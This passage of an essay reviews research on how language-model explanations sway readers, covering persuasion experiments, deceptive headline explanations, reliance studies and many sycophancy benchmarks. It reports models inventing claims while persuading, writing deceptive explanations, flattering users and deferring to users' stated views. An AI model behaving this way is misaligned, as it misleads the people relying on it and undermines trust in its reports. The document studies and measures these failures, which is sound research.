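The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. They put the participant's starting opinion and written reasons into the model's instructions, trained a model on conversations labelled with such details, and picked each reply with a reward model that had access to them. None of the methods added more than 1 point in any experiment.

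The number of factual claims predicted persuasion much better. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between settings, and 75% among models whose later training was done by their developers. Models told to use facts and evidence were also more persuasive than models told to use psychological persuasion techniques, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values.

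This is evidence against the idea that AI systems persuade people mainly by mirroring them individually. A model given someone's opinion and reasons had much of what it needed to tailor its case to them, but this information made it less than half a point more persuasive. The models may still have mirrored people in subtler ways. Every participant typed replies, so even a model without a profile could respond to the individual, and conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message from the same model. The task also excluded the most common kind of individual mirroring, sycophantic explanations, because they leave readers' beliefs unchanged and would count as no persuasion on this measure.

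It is harder to rule out that persuasive explanations reflect what readers in general expect. Most people expect someone who knows a subject to have plenty of facts about it. A model can produce many specific claims for any position, and these may suggest that real support exists somewhere, a little like the jargon in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments.

The models' claims also became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. The fact-checking system rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, it rated 62% as accurate under the instruction to use facts and evidence and 78% under the other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would raise persuasion from 9.4 points in an average conversation to 15.9, and the number of checkable claims from 5.6 to 22.1. The share of inaccurate claims would rise from 16.0% to 29.7%.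 A reader would therefore get about three times as many accurate claims and seven times as many inaccurate ones.

The false claims seem to have been a by-product of this, not the cause of the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it was no more persuasive than when they asked it for facts, but this is a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The stronger evidence is that settings with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

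If the number of claims matters and their accuracy doesn't, a false claim moves people about as far as a true one. A persuader then gains nothing from lying as such, but one who runs out of true claims loses little by inventing more.

### False reasons for a news headline

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied short reasons that follow "This is true because" or "This is false because". These give a model fewer chances to bring in evidence than a long conversation does. In the experiment, 589 people rated how true various statements were, from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI system's verdict, with or without a reason, and could revise their rating. GPT-3, now an old model, had written an honest reason for the right verdict and a deceptive one for the wrong verdict.

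For news headlines, a wrong verdict with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The verdict alone therefore accounted for roughly 70% of the total effect.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. They suggest that novelty or emotional content may be responsible, but the difference could also come from the measure, which was how far a rating moved in either direction. If people already leaned toward the right answer, an honest explanation could move them only a little further, while a deceptive one could move them across most of the scale. The comparison also wasn't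 in their preregistered plan. The results are better evidence that false explanations can persuade very well than that they persuade better than true ones.

Readers did notice when some explanations were logically invalid, meaning that they wouldn't have established the verdict even if they had been true. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid, which is about as much as a deceptive explanation added on average. For true headlines, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Attention to logic therefore gives some protection against bad inferences, but not against valid arguments from invented facts, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's multiplication of a cosine it had made up.

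People who rated their knowledge of a headline's topic more highly were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. Scores on a test of reflective thinking made no clear difference. The researchers had filtered the explanations for quality, so unfiltered output from the same model would probably have persuaded less.

### Do explanations help people judge an AI's answer?

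The experiments described so far measured how much people's beliefs changed. Other studies ask people to accept or reject an AI's answer, which gives the two rates needed to calculate the likelihood ratio. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no and two-choice questions. The AI's answer was right half the time and appeared alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both.

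| What participants saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

A ratio below 1 means that a participant's agreement was slight evidence against the answer. This happened because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible from the start. The differences between the rows are more informative than the values themselves. Explanations increased participants' agreement with, and confidence in, both right and wrong answers. They also made people much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which fits Nguyen's idea that a feeling of clarity ends inquiry.

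Sources helped more because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link.

Participants were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation happened to contradict itself, but they still agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. For example, one explanation supported the answer "yes" to whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which is roughly half.

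Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found much the same in a different task in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. In this preregistered experiment, 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations made no clear difference to accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and in an unplanned analysis, this extra reliance came largely from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive style seems to have put some people off. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), AI models standing in for human judges showed a similar pattern, with more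 confidence but no more accuracy.

### A worked example: arguments for and against

If an explanation that argues for its answer persuades readers whether or not the answer is right, one remedy might be to include the arguments against it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with readers who could follow an explanation but would struggle to check it. The participants had finished high school, and the mathematics, physics and chemistry problems came from an entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

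The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the model's answer. The other four groups also saw either the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, a one-sided explanation that argued for the answer, or a two-sided explanation that argued for and against it.

For the one-sided explanation, the likelihood ratio is 74.0 ÷ 58.0, or about 1.28. Half the answers were right, so the odds before any judgement were 1 to 1. A participant's acceptance should therefore raise the probability that an answer is right from 50% to 1.28 ÷ 2.28, or about 56%.

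| Participants saw the answer and | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | Rough 95% range | Belief after acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 | 0.9 to 1.4 | 53% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 56% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 56% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 | 1.1 to 1.7 | 58% |
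| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 | 1.1 to 1.9 | 59% |

All of these ratios are low. Even in the best condition, a reader who thought an answer 50% likely should raise that only to 59% after being convinced, and one who started at 20% should end at about 27%.

Palod and colleagues also report false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, false trust equals 1 ÷ (1 + likelihood ratio), which gives 47.3% for the answer alone and 40.9% for the two-sided explanation. It depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If 90% of the answers had been right and people had accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates, false trust would have been about 9% and 7%. The likelihood ratio would have stayed the same, so it better measures what an explanation contributes.

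The researchers draw a sharper contrast between two-sided explanations and other kinds than their figures support. They conclude that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and they describe reasoning traces and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative". But people who saw a reasoning trace judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same as people who saw a two-sided explanation. Compared with the answer alone, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. The reasoning summary raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, an effect the paper reports only for the two-sided explanation.

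The two-sided explanation stood out because people who saw it were more cautious. Out of 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, they accepted about seven fewer of each than people who saw a trace. That makes the two-sided explanation better when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might with a medical dose. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, neither explanation is better than the other.

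The study is also too small to rank the conditions. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements by 25 people. The ranges in the table are calculated as if every judgement were independent, which makes them too narrow, and they still overlap almost completely. By the same rough calculation, even the gap between the two-sided explanation and the answer alone could be due to chance.

Results for the readers who most needed help were mixed. Among participants who said they couldn't solve a problem, accuracy was 58.9% with the reasoning trace, 56.7% with the two-sided explanation and 46.7% with only the answer. Among those who thought they might solve it given time, accuracy was highest with the two-sided explanation, at 64.0%. These subgroups are even smaller, so the difference in ranking between them is weak evidence about which readers benefit from which kind of help.

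Two-sided explanations, which argue both for and against an answer, remain promising but need a much larger trial. They could plausibly help because the case against the answer can mention what a one-sided explanation leaves out. But if the same system writes both sides, it can still leave out important facts by choosing a weak objection.

Participants said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, even though another model had written it afterwards, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were right less often (55.8% compared with 66.7%). These are correlations, because the study didn't control whether participants found a trace helpful.

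### Does it matter that models persuade with evidence?

In *Language models are persuasive* (Stafford, 2025), the psychologist Tom Stafford draws a hopeful conclusion from Hackenburg and colleagues' results. He argues that AI systems have no special power over people. They persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and tricks such as personal targeting add little. In his view, a persuader who depends on evidence has to work with the facts, and over time this gives an advantage to whoever has the better case. Lies may work for a while, but people will stop trusting systems that lie.

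Much of the evidence in this section supports him. People in these experiments changed their minds when they met new information, as reasonable people should. They discounted some invalid arguments and some contradictions, and corrections worked. When Costello and colleagues restricted the model to accurate claims, it was clearly more persuasive arguing for the truth than against it. Most of the models' claims in the political conversations were also accurate, so people weren't foolish to listen.

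The argument is weakest where it moves from persuading with evidence to persuading with facts, because participants saw claims presented as evidence and mostly had no way to know which were true. Stafford recognizes part of this problem, remarking that a model that lets accuracy slip in pursuit of persuasion sounds a lot like the formal definition of bullshit, which is speech that ignores whether it is true. He answers that trust will erode in the long run if models sacrifice accuracy.

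Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested something close to that prediction in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. In the first four discussions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth measured how much trust the model had gained or lost.

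Participants adjusted their trust when they learned the correct answer after each discussion. They went along with a consistently accurate model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they went along with the accurate model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time, so being consistently wrong did not reduce the model's influence. Participants had only four short discussions, and over a longer period people may hear from friends or the news that a system is unreliable. Still, Stafford's correction depends on people finding out when they were misled, which may never happen with the moral and social questions that Nguyen had in mind.

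Jones and colleagues also compared true and false claims directly. True claims were more persuasive only when participants were already very confident in their own answer, perhaps because those participants knew something they could check the argument against. That would explain why true claims do worst on questions people can't already answer, which are the ones they most want explained.

In the same study, flattery had the strongest association with success of the strategies the researchers identified in the conversations, which complicates the idea that persuasion comes mostly from evidence. This is a correlation from a setting quite different from a political discussion, so it doesn't overturn Hackenburg and colleagues' results, and the two findings can both be true. A model can flatter everyone without having any information about them.

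## Does the explanation change when only the reader changes?

An explanation can consist entirely of true statements and still give its reader no evidence if the system picks those statements to suit what the reader already believes. The reader would then have received much the same explanation whether the belief was right or wrong, so it doesn't help them tell which.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths work out how a sycophantic chatbot affects a perfectly rational reader. The reader has some evidence that leaves several hypotheses open. They pick one, with a probability equal to how strongly they believe it, and tell the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot replies with an example of how the world really works, whichever hypothesis the reader picked. A sycophantic one replies with an example that would be typical if the reader's hypothesis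 were true. In both cases the reader assumes the example came from the world and updates their beliefs using Bayes' rule.

### Surer, but no closer to the truth

Suppose one of two possible rules determines which sets of three numbers are allowed, and the reader doesn't know which. The narrow rule allows 10 triples, and the broad rule allows those 10 and 90 others. Each of the 10 shared triples has a 1 in 10 chance of coming up under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the broad rule, so each one the reader sees multiplies the odds in favor of the narrow rule by 10.

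Now suppose the broad rule is true and the reader starts with a 50% belief in the narrow rule. An unbiased chatbot draws from all 100 triples, so its first example has a 90% chance of disproving the narrow rule. All three of its first examples would fit the narrow rule only once in 1,000 tries. But if the reader names the narrow rule to a sycophantic chatbot, every example comes from the 10 triples that fit it. The reader's belief in the narrow rule rises to 91% after one example, 99% after two and 99.9% after three.

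All three examples obey the true rule, and the reader's arithmetic is correct, but the reader made a wrong assumption about where the examples came from. This chatbot would have shown the same triples if the narrow rule had been true, so the real likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader's belief should have stayed at 50%.

Across many such readers, average belief in the narrow rule stays at 50%, even though each reader becomes much surer which rule is right. Half of them name the narrow rule, see one example and rise to 91%. The other half name the broad rule, so the chatbot draws their example from the 100 triples. Nine in ten of these readers see a triple that rules out the narrow rule, and their belief in it drops to zero. The rest see a triple that fits both rules and rise to 91%, so this half averages about 9%. The average of the two halves is 50%.

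Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any set of hypotheses. The examples turn up exactly as often as the readers' own beliefs predicted, so on average readers learn nothing from them. For the proof to apply, readers only have to be unaware of how the chatbot picks its examples. They don't have to be biased or want to be right.

### The 2-4-6 task

The number triples come from an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. He told 29 people that 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. He then told them whether each triple fit. Many people suspect something like "even numbers going up by two", try 8-10-12 and learn that it fits. The rule was only that the numbers increase, so trying 1-2-3 would have been far more useful, because it also fits and would have shown them that their guess was wrong.

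*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment in which six people got the rule right on their first attempt and 21 found it eventually. The six had tried 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for those who were wrong at first.

Batista and Griffiths ran a version in which the chatbot, GPT-5.1, supplied the triples. Their true rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, 557 participants saw a triple, stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the researchers varied how the chatbot chose the next ones:

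| How the chatbot chose triples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number triples | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default behaviour, with no instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the default chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as people who saw random examples, and they became more confident. The random examples helped mostly by disproving wrong guesses. About 70% of the people who saw them still didn't find the rule, but their confidence fell sharply, as it should when a guess fails.

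In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise the participants' thinking, and 11.8% of the participants found the rule. Praise didn't seem to make the default chatbot any worse at this task, which fits the idea that the harm comes from the choice of examples. However, the study wasn't designed to separate the effect of praise from the effect of the examples.

Some of the comparisons are weaker than the main result. Participants who saw triples chosen to contradict their guess did not discover the rule significantly more often than those who saw triples chosen to fit it (14.1% against 8.4%, p = 0.143). If the only problem were choosing examples that fit the guess, choosing ones that contradict it should have clearly helped. One possible reason it didn't is that a single contradiction often suggests another rule that is too narrow. A participant who guesses "goes up by two" and then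 sees 2-8-14 may switch to "goes up by equal steps".

The comparison between random examples and the default chatbot was exploratory, but the gap was large, at 23.6 points (95% confidence interval: 13 to 34). In the random group, 16.1% of participants never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose triples fitted their guess. People may have left because the random triples frustrated them. Even if everyone who left had failed, roughly 25% of the random group would have found the rule, so dropout can't explain the difference in discovery, though it does make the exact change in confidence less certain.

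The task is also abstract, and the stakes were tiny. People don't come to it with strong beliefs about even numbers, and Batista and Griffiths say the effect could be weaker or stronger for political and social beliefs. The experiment doesn't establish why the default chatbot behaved as it did. Training for approval is one possible reason, but the chatbot may also have treated a stated guess as a request to check it.

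Language models have a similar weakness when they look for the rule themselves. Jhaveri and colleagues had eleven model configurations propose triples for up to 45 turns. With ordinary instructions, the models found between 6% and 73% of the rules. Most of the triples they proposed fitted their current guess. One version of Qwen3-32B proposed about seven such triples for every one that could have contradicted its guess. Models that tried more triples that could contradict their guess tended to find more rules.

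Telling models to construct opposites, or to look for a rule and its complement together, raised average success from 42% to 56% among those that reason before they answer. Some models that answered without reasoning first did much worse when told to look for a rule and its complement. The success rates are dated because the strongest model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is now well behind the best current models.

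This is a bias toward the model's own guess, so it differs from sycophancy. But the two could combine badly if a model adopts the reader's hypothesis at the start of a conversation and then tests it as weakly as it tests its own, because neither the model nor the reader would be looking for a counterexample.

### Giving the same facts to different readers

The most direct way to measure how much an explanation depends on its reader is to give the system the same facts twice, changing only what the reader believes. This works even when nobody knows the correct explanation. Suppose a system names overwatering as a plant's problem 70% of the time when the gardener suspects it and 20% of the time when the gardener doubts it. The 50-point difference estimates λ, the rate at which the system follows its reader instead of its own signal. When the system follows the reader, it names overwatering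 for every gardener who suspects it and for none who doubts it. The gardener's belief has no effect when the system uses its own signal, so those cases cancel in the subtraction.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, applied this idea to 106 models and 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. The models could answer only yes or no. Parikh asked about both options in each pair to cancel out any preference a model had for one of them. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by 24 points on average and rose in 105 of the 106 models. Agreeing about a cat's name harms no one, so the increase measures the user's influence and not the model's errors.

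Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often a model agrees with the user. Many recent models agree less when the user writes "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when the user asks a neutral question. For Claude Fable 5, agreement fell by 32 points. When "maybe?" replaced "right?", the same model agreed 14 points more than with the neutral question. Parikh concludes that the newer models resist a particular construction but still go along with the user's preference when it is worded differently. A benchmark that always uses the same phrase could therefore suggest that a model no longer follows the user's preference when it has only stopped responding to that phrase.

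The wording of the neutral question matters just as much. The average effect of "right?" was −1.4 points with one wording and −17.0 with another, for nearly the same models.

The UK AI Security Institute found a 24-percentage-point gap in sycophancy between questions and other inputs that expressed the same claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy when the user asked a question. So it helps to ask "What turns tomato leaves yellow?" instead of saying it must be the watering. Parikh's results suggest that a question loses much of this benefit if the user also reveals the answer they hope for.

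### Pushback and false premises

Other tests let the model answer first and then have the user object. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) did this with mathematical and medical questions, testing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The objections ranged from a plain contradiction to one with an invented citation. The paper reported sycophancy in 58.19% of cases, a figure that many later papers repeat.

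That total combines changes from a wrong answer to a right one (43.52% of cases) with changes from a right answer to a wrong one (14.66%). About three quarters of the changes counted as sycophancy therefore improved the answer. *FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark, criticizes *SycEval* for putting justified and unjustified changes under one label. The criticism is fair, but even an improvement is reassuring only if the model would have resisted an equally confident user who was wrong.

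The wording of the objections can also distort the result. *SycEval* reported that models gave in slightly more often when the objection came before their answer than after it, at least in mathematics (61.75% against 56.52%). Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that among the weaker objections, the early ones named a specific answer, while the late ones only questioned whether the model was sure. They added a late objection that names an answer. Naming one made models follow the user 14 to 50 points more often. When both objections named an answer, models gave in less to the early one in three of the five model conditions, the reverse of what *SycEval* reported.

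Gupta and colleagues also moved an instruction about the format of the answer from the objection into the question. On the same items, this raised the rate at which one small model gave in by 19 points and lowered another's by 8. They used open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the effect sizes may not carry over to the commercial models that Fanous and colleagues tested, but the comparison is flawed for any model.

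A third kind of test includes the reader's mistake in the request. *BrokenMath* (2025) asks models to prove theorems that have been altered to be false. The best response identifies the statement as false, disproves it and recovers the original theorem. A sycophantic response offers a proof of the false statement. This test is closer to explanation than one in which the model only changes its answer, because the model has to invent an argument, which may look sound.

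A model may repeat a user's false premise because it would have made the same mistake on its own. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study with 1.2 million medical trials, deals with this in two ways. In some trials, the model's instructions contain the verified answer. In others, the model answers before it sees the false claim, and the researchers keep only the conversations in which that first answer was right.

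### What a single rate hides

The most careful recent measurements come from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), which reports about 760,000 controlled trials on eleven commercial models. Each trial replays a question and an answer, adds one line from the user, and asks the model to answer again. A matched control omits only the user's line. The effect of the line is the share of answers that change with it minus the share that change without it. The control is necessary because models sometimes change their answers even without the user's line. On one arithmetic task, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time.

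One set of questions asked whether the narrator of a short story had done something wrong. In some trials the user stated the opposite verdict with fair confidence. In others the user tentatively questioned the model's answer without offering a verdict:

| Model | Effect of an opposing opinion | Effect of a tentative challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 points | +4.0 points |
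| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 points | +21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 points | +15.2 points |

Ranking these four models by the first column gives the opposite impression from ranking them by the second. Across ten models, the two kinds of pressure produced almost unrelated rankings, with a correlation of −0.01, so which model is least sycophantic depends on what the user says.

The effect of an opposing opinion also depends on how settled the question is for the model. Huang and Zhang first asked each question 21 times to see how consistently the model answered. The effect was about 40 points larger where a model's own answers were divided than where all 21 agreed. On the ten questions where Claude Sonnet 5's answers were divided, it was 91.7 points. People tend to ask for explanations of things that aren't obvious, so a low average may understate the effect on the explanations they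 get.

Even a judgment that a model gave consistently could change when a user disagreed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 21 times out of 21 that it was acceptable for a narrator to clean an open wound with water, but it called the action wrong after a user expressed the opposite view in one line.

Moral stories have no agreed correct answers, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems that ask a model to track two counters through many rounds. These showed whether a model that changed its answer had redone the calculation. Under most kinds of polite pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out fresh calculations in 70% to 91% of its replies, compared with 15% in the control. Between 85% and 94% of the recalculated replies reached the correct answer, and the model was far more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one.

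When the user stated an opposing opinion and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no new work, it changed its answer 98% of the time, and it changed right answers more often than wrong ones. Counting only changed answers would make both models look unstable and hide the fact that Haiku was mostly deferring to the user while the other model was checking its work.

Nearly all these tests score the final answer, but a reader of an explanation also relies on the reasons. *FIGS* points out that *SycEval* passes a model that keeps the correct answer but examines the user's premises unevenly. A model could give different readers the same verdict but different evidence, much as the triples in the 2-4-6 task were all valid but selected. To catch this, a tester has to compare which facts each reader received and which the system left out.

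### How much weight does a reader's belief deserve?

An AI system is justified in shifting its explanation somewhat toward what the reader believes, because that belief can be evidence. If gardeners who suspect overwatering are right 80% of the time, and those who doubt it are also right 80% of the time, the suspicion has a likelihood ratio of 4. A system that put the probability of overwatering at 50% should raise it to 80% when a gardener reports this suspicion. It would be ignoring useful information if it stayed at 50%, but going as high as 95% would be sycophantic.

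Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate the justified part of such a shift from the excess. They asked models for probabilities on uncertain matters, such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action was morally acceptable. They compared the answers when no one had expressed an opinion, when a named third person believed in a certain outcome, and when the user did. If the model knows nothing else about the third person or the user, their opinions carry roughly the same information, so any extra movement toward the user's opinion is a sign of sycophancy.

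They measured changes in log odds, the logarithm of the odds, so that a move from 1% to 2% isn't lost beside a move from 50% to 60%. The table converts their average shifts into what would happen to a probability of 50%:

| Model | After a third person's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |

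GPT-4o mini shifted by 10 points in response to the user's opinion, but it would have shifted by 8 for anybody's, and a test without the third person would not have separated the two. For the smallest Llama model, the whole shift depended on the opinion being the user's. The third person is an imperfect comparison, because a model may also trust strangers too much, and mentioning only one person's view may hint at what the user thinks.

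Atwell and colleagues also checked whether each model's probabilities fit together. Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 40% chance of success. It also estimates that a friendly opening would occur in 60% of successful negotiations and 30% of failed ones. After a friendly opening, Bayes' rule gives

(0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 57%

If the model instead answers 65%, and 75% once the user predicts success, the user's opinion has raised its error from 8 points to 18. If the model had underreacted to the opening and answered 50%, the same user might have pushed it up to 57% and made it look perfectly rational. Such cases were common in the experiment. Sycophancy tended to increase the error of models that had overreacted to the evidence and reduce the error of those that had underreacted. Atwell and colleagues call this improvement being right for the wrong reason.

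The calculation doesn't require known correct answers, so it works for moral questions, but a model can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong about everything. It also gives the user's opinion no weight, because the 57% depends only on the friendly opening. The comparison with a third person is more useful for deciding how much weight a particular reader's belief deserves, and a record of how often that reader has been right would be better still.

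*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tested four more recent models, two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra), by attaching a false claim to factual questions and changing who made it. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but far more often still when it came from an apparently credible expert or reference. It made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer. So for factual questions, hiding the reader's belief from the model should reduce these errors much more than having only a private grader see the answer.

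These experiments also give a reason not to choose a model only for its resistance to users. Claude Opus 5 adopted a suggestion 21% of the time when it came from a user and 27% of the time when it came from a source described as reliable. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Opus 5 resisted users largely because it resisted suggestions from either source, and instructions against sycophancy pushed other models toward doing the same. A system that never changes its explanation would pass every reader-change test, but it would also ignore useful corrections.

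### A protocol for people with a breakthrough

In 2025 a writer called eggsyntax published advice on the forum LessWrong for people who believe they have made a scientific discovery with a chatbot's help. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* begins with a version of the reader-change test. The person should:

1. Open a leading model that has never discussed the idea, ideally from a new account, with memory and personalization off.
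2. Decide how much weight to give its answer before seeing it.
3. Attach a description of the idea and ask for a critical analysis, without revealing whose idea it is.
4. Not take the criticism back to the original chatbot, which will probably explain it away.

With the suggested prompt, the user asks the model whether the work is valid and new, whether the mathematics is right, and whether the author is doing real research or is one of the many people who have been fooled. The user also asks it to assign probabilities to several hypotheses. If the idea survives, eggsyntax recommends publicly registering a prediction that could fail, running the experiment, and only then sending researchers a short, modest summary.

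The advice about a new account has some support. Jain and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that giving models this kind of context, especially a stored profile of the user, tended to make them more agreeable. Hiding who the author is is also easy. One commenter tells models that an idea came from the internet, and another shows them a grant application without mentioning that it is their own.

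Commenters also found that the test can fail. One submitted a deliberately eccentric essay arguing that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used from a new account, praised it, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were more critical. eggsyntax had noticed the same leniency and planned to stop recommending Gemini. Another commenter had GPT-5 Pro revise a long document they hadn't read, and the model then ranked the result above several well-known essays. Removing the author takes away one reason for praise, but the model may still rate the kind of writing that models produce highly.

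Charlie Steiner objected to the claim that an idea needs a quantitative hypothesis and an experiment to qualify as science, because plenty of good science consists of observation, better instruments or a simpler account of known results. An outsider might also feel that eggsyntax was using the standard against them. Steiner would instead ask whether the person knows the current state of the field. eggsyntax largely agreed, but feared that anyone who had been fooled would assume an exception applied to them. Leaving out exceptions seems reasonable in a short warning, though it makes the advice a poor definition of science.

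Another commenter thought people should engage with a model's criticisms instead of deciding beforehand how much its verdict will count. eggsyntax replied that without such a commitment, people can too easily dismiss an unwelcome answer. People can do both, since they can decide how much the verdict will count and still read the arguments. The same commenter suggested asking for earlier work on the idea instead of asking whether it is new, because models are more likely to call something new than to report that a search found nothing.

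A favourable verdict from the fresh model is weaker evidence than it will seem. If one claimed breakthrough in 100 is real, and the model gives a favourable verdict to 90% of the real ones and 30% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 3, so a favourable verdict raises the probability that a claim is real from 1% to about 3%. A critical verdict can also mislead, because a prompt that mentions people who have been fooled makes the model more likely to conclude that the person asking has been fooled too.

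Testing how much the model's answers depend on its reader takes at least two conversations about the same document. The user could say in one that the idea comes from a colleague they admire, and in the other that it comes from a rival they expect to be wrong. Running each version several times helps, since answers vary by chance. If the criticisms change with the framing, they are partly a response to the user.

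### The error that every reader shares

None of these tests can detect a mistake that is the same for every reader. Imagine two systems that ignore their readers' beliefs. The first supports 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The second has learned so many popular misconceptions that it supports 50% of each. Both have a λ of zero and would get a perfect score, but the likelihood ratio is 4 for the first and 1 for the second.

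The protocol for breakthroughs has the same limit. A new account removes the user's history but doesn't change the model's training text, and a second model from another company was probably trained on many of the same pages. If the gardener asks three models from three new accounts, without mentioning any suspicion, and all three attribute the yellow leaves to watering, the gardener's belief can't have caused the agreement, but a widely repeated mistake about yellow leaves could have.

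## Does the explanation change when only the facts change?

To expose a mistake that a model makes with every reader, the tester has to change the facts about the plant and keep the gardener the same. If the soil has been dry for a month and the model still blames overwatering, its explanation doesn't depend on how wet the soil is.

In *The American Soldier* (1949), a review of a huge study of American soldiers in the Second World War, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld showed how little an explanation can depend on the facts. He listed some of the study's findings, each with a short reason why it was to be expected. Grogan-Kaylor's *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer* quotes three of them: better-educated men had more psychoneurotic symptoms than less educated men, men from the country were usually in better spirits than men from cities, and Southerners coped better than Northerners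 with the heat of the South Sea Islands. Lazarsfeld asked why anyone would spend money on establishing such obvious things. He then revealed that every statement was the opposite of what the researchers had found, although in the last case they had found only that Southerners did no better than Northerners. Readers had found the false versions just as easy to accept.

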